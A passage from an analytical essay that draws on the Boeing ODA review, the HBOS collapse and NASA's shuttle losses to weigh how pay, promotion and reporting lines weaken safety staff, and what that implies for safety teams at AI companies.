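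The panel did not measure how often managers retaliated. Some unit members described changes in their leaders' behaviour or in their assignments, but a manager may reassign an engineer for ordinary reasons. On the other hand, some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have discouraged them from complaining.

Boeing's executives had only a small direct financial stake in product safety. Product safety accounted for 5 of the 116 percentage points in the company's formula for their 2022 annual bonus. Under the formula alone, a product safety score of zero would have reduced the bonus by about 4%.

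The panel recommended that Boeing and the FAA consider no longer including managers from outside the unit in the annual audits. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations that September, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

At an AI company, the equivalent of a salary ranking might be the annual review that determines a researcher's next stock award. If the head of a model-building team influences that review, a safety researcher may hesitate to delay the team's launch, even if safety and capabilities staff earn the same on average. The 2009 pay principle for banks addresses the same danger.

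### Low standing at HBOS

HBOS, formed by the 2001 merger of Halifax and the Bank of Scotland, failed in October 2008 and needed a government rescue. Its Corporate Division lost about £25 billion on loans between 2008 and 2011, a fifth of its loan book at the end of 2008. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, whose findings UK Parliament summarised in *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”* (2013), called the weaknesses of the bank's central risk function "a matter of design, not accident".

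Bright Law's *Case study* reproduces the Commission's explanation. Risk staff had low status compared with the lending divisions, which held the power. Successive group risk directors had little experience of risk work and knew their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. A director who hopes to run a lending division next has a reason not to offend the people in charge of it, even without a threat, and higher pay would not remove that reason.

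Differences between the bank's divisions give some support to the Commission's view. Senior managers and central risk staff knew retail banking best, and the Retail Division was more willing to involve them. They challenged the Corporate, International and Treasury divisions much less, and those three made the largest losses. But the divisions were in different businesses, so Retail might have lost less even if its checks had been as weak as theirs.

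The best-known dispute about HBOS's risk staff concerns Paul Moore, head of group regulatory risk from 2002 to 2005. He told MPs that he had repeatedly warned the board about excessive risks and that executives had thwarted him, according to Professional Adviser's *HBOS sacked and gagged bank risk whistleblower*. The accounting firm KPMG found that he had not lost his post for being "excessively robust in the discharge of his functions", as Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job* reports, but KPMG was also the bank's auditor, which is a reason for some caution. James Crosby, the chief executive who removed Moore, later resigned from the board of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's bank regulator, amid an uproar in Parliament over the case, according to Kamakura's *A case study in risk management failure*, though his resignation does not settle who was right.

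The case against HBOS does not depend on Moore's account. The FSA had known about weaknesses in the bank's risk management since the end of 2002, and in December 2004 it found that the central risk function still lacked the influence it needed. An enforcement notice on the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) website also criticises the bank for treating risk management as a constraint on the business.

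Moore blamed the reporting lines as well as individuals. City AM's *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned* reports his testimony that executives responsible for growth may not act properly on concerns that would hinder it. He wanted risk staff to report to non-executive directors instead, but added that HBOS's non-executives were not always qualified for that role.

### Where the cases differ

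Managers had a hold over the people who checked them in every case, but they had it through different resources.

| Case | Staffing | Source of managers' hold | Link to the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Too few people | Reporting lines | A better safety programme might have prevented it |
| Columbia | Chronic understaffing | Budgets and reporting lines | One of several organisational causes |
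| Boeing | Sufficient, but losing experience | Pay, furloughs and careers | Outside the panel's remit |
| HBOS | Directors with little risk experience | Promotion prospects | An important reason why risky lending went unchecked |

A remedy for one organisation might do little for another. NASA's safety staff needed more people and their own budget. Boeing's unit already had enough people, but its members needed protection from the managers who influenced their pay. HBOS's risk directors lacked the expertise to judge a commercial loan, and more money would not have given it to them.

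None of the inquiries traced the weakness to safety staff earning less than the people whose work they checked. These cases therefore do little to support the idea that equal pay would make an AI company's safety team effective.

### Hindsight and missing comparisons

Inquiries usually start with a failure, which can make a common weakness look like a cause. Suppose 100 organisations do equally dangerous work and 80 of them have weak safety teams. One in ten fails, whether its team is weak or strong. Investigators who study the 10 failures will find weak teams at 8 of them, and could conclude that weak teams led to the failures. But the share is the same among the 90 organisations that survived, 72 of which have weak teams.

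The Rogers Commission praised NASA's Apollo-era safety programme, but the Columbia board pointed out that NASA's safety offices depended on the human spaceflight programme for money throughout the years before Challenger, including during the Moon landings. Financial dependence may make an accident more likely, but it cannot explain the shuttle losses by itself.

Unlike most inquiries, the Columbia board also studied organisations with good safety records. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had run reactors for a combined total of more than 5,500 years without a reactor accident. It keeps authority over technical requirements separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Its director serves for at least eight years, whereas none of OpenAI's first three heads of Preparedness stayed in the post for a full year.

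The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Launches with its involvement failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Independent checking may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups may have used different rockets and had different budgets. The board also chose its examples because they were successful, and did not look for organisations that had failed despite having equally independent safety staff.

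Hindsight also makes warning signs look clearer than they were. By 2003 NASA had listed 4,222 shuttle hazards in the most critical categories and granted waivers for 3,233 of them. Investigators who knew that foam had destroyed Columbia could go straight to the records on foam, but a safety officer before the flight would have had to pick foam out from thousands of other hazards.

HBOS also looked healthy. *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), by the FCA and PRA, the two regulators that replaced the FSA, notes that the bank's profits grew by double digits in all but one of the years up to the end of 2006. The regulators blame its managers for having no strategy that could cope with a global crisis, not for failing to predict one. Their evidence included around a quarter of a million documents and interviews with 80 people, according to Blue and Green Tomorrow's *Publication of the PRA and FCA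 review into the failure of HBOS*.

The weak risk function was only one of the bank's problems. The board had chosen a strategy of rapid growth, the bank relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets, and the FSA did not follow up on its own concerns. According to the summary published by the Bank of England, both the board and the control functions failed to challenge executives effectively. Stronger risk staff might have limited the losses but might not have saved the bank.

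Later accounts that rely on an inquiry's evidence can make its conclusions seem better established than they are, because they don't confirm those conclusions independently. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, observes that journalists and academics relied on the Rogers Commission's evidence and mostly added analysis that confirmed its view.

Warnings given before a failure are less vulnerable to hindsight than findings made after it. The General Accounting Office criticised NASA's safety funding 13 years before Columbia was lost, and the FSA noted the weakness of HBOS's risk function almost four years before the bank failed. Two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn them about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in, and those emails are valuable for the same reason. To judge how informative such warnings are, investigators would also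 need to collect warnings that preceded launches where nothing went wrong.
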